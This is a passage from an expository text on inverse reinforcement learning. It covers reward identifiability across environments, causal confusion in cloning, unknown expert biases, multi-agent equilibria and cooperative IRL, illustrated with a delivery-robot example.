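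A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations doesn't have to choose a reward, because policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under all reward weights. It doesn't need to know the expert's reward as long as it works in the expert's environment, has the expert's abilities, and acts alongside the same partners, behaving as before.

The protection can survive a change of environment. If the learner repeated the 2004 search in a simulator of the new streets, with features that record only the robot's location, it would match the operator's old totals by turning right. But the old totals may no longer be achievable or a sensible compromise. Suppose the operator averaged 7 units of progress and 1 unit of time near pedestrians, written (7, 1), and after the roadworks the robot must choose between routes with (9, 3) and (5, 0). The faster route scores higher with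 weights of (0.5, −0.5), 3 to 2.5, while the slower one scores higher with weights of (0, −1), 0 to −3. The demonstrations fit both sets of weights, and being close to (7, 1) is no longer a reason to prefer either route.

A learner whose abilities differ from the experts' has the same problem, like the player who could not collect the star. Having different partners also causes problems, even when the environment and abilities stay the same. As Bergerault and colleagues showed, learners who match the experts perfectly can still have a large Nash gap if the experts never visited some states.

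Gleave and Toyer note that many rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different optimal policies, but perhaps only in states the expert never visited. In that case, a designer who tests the learner only in states from the demonstrations would not find the difference.

### Watching the expert somewhere else

One more demonstration, in which the operator turns right after the roadworks, would settle the question at the fork by ruling out the reward that penalises right turns. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if the learner has a partly random expert's exact policies in two environments that differ enough, it can determine the reward up to an added constant. The learner can also use two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, because comparing a patient person with an impatient one helps to separate what they want now from what they expect later.

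*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two environments to differ enough to identify the reward. The condition comes from a system of linear equations and concerns the rank of a matrix, which a designer can easily check. The paper also gives conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal policy for a particular new environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

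Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their learner starts by requesting demonstrations in every available environment in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable, it calculates how strongly the best policy in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration in the environment where the policy depends on them most. This learner would choose the new street plan, because another run on the old one would reveal nothing about the penalty for turning right.

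After n rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of environments, although the length of the initial phase does. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner has the correct value for how random the expert's choices are. If that value is wrong, the loss increases by an amount proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

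The learner could also ask somebody to compare short clips of runs. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every step possible in the environment, provided the judge's errors follow a particular formula. At the fork, the true reward for a single turn is 0 either way, so a judge who scores only the reward within each clip would choose left half the time. Under the shaped reward, the same judge would choose left 54 per cent of the time. But a real person may well prefer the clip of the left turn because it brings the robot closer to the customer, and the learner would then conclude, again, that right turns are bad.

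### Tests in new mazes and new bodies

When new demonstrations are not available, the designer can restrict the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues split the function that their discriminator learns into two parts,

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The part g is the reward, and h absorbs any shaping. For environments without chance in which the true reward depends only on the state, they prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, under a technical condition on how the states connect. At the fork, such a reward would send the robot right after the roadworks, because swapping the exits changes only which turn leads where.

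In experiments, the learner inferred a reward in one environment and trained a new policy on it in another. Rewards restricted to depend only on the state still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour. Unrestricted rewards sometimes just encouraged the expert's old actions, which no longer worked in the new environment.

Later studies reused these tests, which include a maze with a changed layout and a four-legged "ant" that loses the use of two legs. In *f-IRL* (2020), the disabled ant learned to prop itself on its two useless legs and crawl forwards. The healthy ant never demonstrated this gait, so copying its movements could not have produced it. This is good evidence that the learner had inferred something about the aim. However, the same researchers could not reproduce the performance Fu and colleagues had reported for their own method, and used the published figures for comparison.

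*OPIRL* (2021) likewise reports that inverse reinforcement learning algorithms other than its own did not reach near-optimal performance once the maze changed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had better results with a modified version of Fu and colleagues' method. Its results differed little between two sets of trials with the same target maze, and it takes this as a sign that the learned rewards did not depend on the environments they came from.

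All these tasks suit a reward that depends only on the state. The goal in the maze is to reach a place, and the goal in the ant task is to move forwards. But a driver who dislikes changing lanes has a reward that depends on actions, unless the designer adds the previous lane to the state. If the learned reward could depend only on the state, it would have to account for the driver's behaviour in some other way.

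### Learning to brake when the light is on

A clone can learn to act on an effect of the expert's decision as if it were a cause. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine studied this problem in 2019 and called it *causal confusion*. In their example, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the recordings show the dashboard, the light predicts braking very well, so a clone can learn to brake only when the light is on. This clone scores well on recorded data, but on the road the light doesn't come on until the car brakes, so the clone may drive into a pedestrian. A clone trained without the dashboard in view drives better, even though it has less information.

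De Haan and colleagues found the same effect in Atari games after adding the expert's previous action to the screen. To fix it, they train a network that can work with different subsets of its inputs, then pick a subset using a few expert answers or a few scored trial runs. More recordings of the same kind would not help much, because the light would come on with the braking in those too.

A learner that practises in a simulator and matches feature expectations has some protection against misleading cues, because relying on one would cause many more collisions in its own runs than in the driver's. But the rewards it infers can still depend on such cues. Suppose every customer in the delivery robot's demonstrations happens to have a green door. A weight of 1 on "at the customer's house" explains the routes, but so does a weight of 1 on "at a green door", or any split between the two. The choice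 makes no difference on those streets, but in a district where the neighbours have green doors, the robot may leave the parcel at the wrong house.

### When the expert's mistakes are unknown

So far, the learner could assume that the expert chooses optimally or makes random errors of a particular kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all the person's skills, biases and habits. The learner observes only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

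The operator who turns left at the fork may want to deliver the parcel and be good at it, or may want *not* to deliver it and choose the worst action for that goal every time. Both explanations still fit after the roadworks, and in any other environment, because reversing the goal and the planner together leaves the behaviour unchanged. Observing the operator in more environments therefore doesn't help to tell them apart, although it does help when the expert's planner is known. Without any assumption about the planner, every reward fits every policy. Whatever a robot then does, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

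Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the incompetent saboteur, however far-fetched it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One very short explanation is that the operator gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the operator does, and always takes the highest immediate reward. This requires hardly more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of a person's wishes and biases needs a longer program. The saboteur is also about as simple as the competent operator, since reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language the conclusion is false.

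They conclude that the designer has to supply *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that no observation can establish. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a designer could try to build those in. Asking people what they want also helps, but an answer is itself behaviour, and the learner must still assume that people usually answer honestly.

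A learner that only matches the expert avoids this problem by copying the expert's mistakes too. The problem returns when the designer wants the learner to correct those mistakes, because the learner then has to decide which actions were mistakes.

### What an equilibrium reveals

With several agents, the learner can infer what an agent wants from its actions only by also considering what the others do. Suppose A always goes first at the one-lane bridge and B always waits, and the learner assumes that this is a Nash equilibrium. It can conclude that A likes going first at least as much as a standoff, and that B likes waiting at least as much as a collision. But because B never goes, the learner can't infer anything about A's payoff from a collision, which could be −8 or +100.

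In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) make this point with a game in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or hunt hares alone. If the learner sees both hunt the stag, some rewards that fit this behavior make the stag each hunter's best choice whatever the other does. Others create equilibria that the true game does not have. All optimal policies for a single agent have the same value, but different equilibria of one game can have very different values. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest counting a reward as feasible only if it makes all the true game's equilibria stable. They acknowledge that this is impractical because finding even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

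Methods for games therefore add assumptions. As Freihaut and Ramponi recount, Lin and colleagues began in 2014 with zero-sum games, using a Bayesian method that combines the observed equilibrium with prior beliefs about the rewards. The zero-sum assumption helps because each player's choices then reveal something about the other's payoffs, but it can mislead the learner if it is false. At the bridge, a learner that assumed a zero-sum game would infer from B's decision to wait that a collision is at least as good for A as going first, because whatever is bad for B must be good for A. In 2018, Lin and colleagues extended the approach to games where the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed. They gave separate versions for several types of equilibrium, so whoever uses the method has to decide which type the players are in.

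The learner can infer more when the experts' choices are partly random. Freihaut and Ramponi consider a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player usually chooses the better action but sometimes the worse one, and chooses the worse one less often when the difference in payoff is larger. Suppose one hunter goes for the stag 78 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. If the learner also knows that the payoffs are symmetric and how random each hunter is, it can use these frequencies to write and solve two equations. It finds that joining a partner in the stag hunt yields about 3 more than leaving to catch hares, and that hunting hares when the partner does yields about 1 more than waiting alone for the stag. The learner still doesn't know the payoffs themselves, but it can rule out the misleading games.

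Without symmetry, the learner can recover only the average payoff of each action against the partner's usual behaviour. At the bridge, A's behaviour gives the learner one number, the probability of going, but A's reward has four entries. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a zero-sum game, if the reward is the sum of one term for each player's action, the learner can determine it up to a constant. That condition excludes any immediate reward that depends on how the actions combine, such as the reward for a collision.

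For larger tasks, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave each agent its own discriminator and separated reward from shaping, as Fu and colleagues had. They assume that each agent responds to the others with random errors and that repeated responses settle into a single stable pattern of play, so the method doesn't have to choose among equilibria. In their simulated tasks, the learned rewards agreed better with the true rewards than did the output of the earlier multi-agent adversarial method. The method returns one reward for each agent and does not describe the other rewards that would fit the demonstrations.

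None of these methods solves the problem at the charger, because a reward inferred from the recordings can take any value in states that the experts never visit. Occasional random moves by the experts would help, but a clone would need the same rare moves. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with 1/p⁴, where p is the probability of the rarest action. This factor alone is 100 million if p is 1 per cent.

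### Demonstrations meant to teach

An expert who wants the learner to succeed can try to reveal the goal as well as perform the task. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a model of this situation called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A human and a robot play a game with a single shared reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, and only the human observes θ. Because they share the reward, both benefit if the human's actions reveal θ.

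In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who maximizes the value of their own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot can therefore learn less from an optimal demonstration than from a slightly worse one chosen to be informative.

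The benefit in this example is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the human and the robot earn about 69.3 when the human demonstrates informatively, compared with 69 when the human simply performs well. The benefit is larger when a good performance reveals less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested navigation on a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, which reveals little about the rest. A teacher visits several good areas, and the robot did better after seeing those demonstrations.

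One objection is that the teacher must anticipate how the robot will interpret the demonstration. If the robot in the grid only matched feature expectations, it would copy the whole tour and do worse than if it had watched an ordinary expert. Teaching helps only if the robot infers a reward and then plans for itself.

The model also assumes that the human knows θ and acts sensibly on it. If the robot doesn't know what kinds of mistakes the human makes, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, because the robot can't tell which actions are meant to teach it and which are mistakes. The model allows a cooperative robot to respond by asking or by waiting for more evidence, if those actions are available to it. But the robot can only consider values of θ that the designer included, so if those values cover paperclips and staples but not staplers, it will interpret everything the human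 does as information about paperclips and staples.

A less demanding arrangement is to correct the robot only when it goes wrong. Kareem Amin, Jiang and Singh call this *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*. The robot acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than the person would have done, it receives a demonstration. The aim is to keep the number of surprises small. For the delivery robot, a single surprise after the roadworks would be enough to rule out the penalty on right turns, and the only harm would be one late parcel. The method suits tasks where mistakes do as little harm as that. If the middle-lane driver in fact disliked collisions, a learner with brakes might discover this only after hitting a car it could have avoided.
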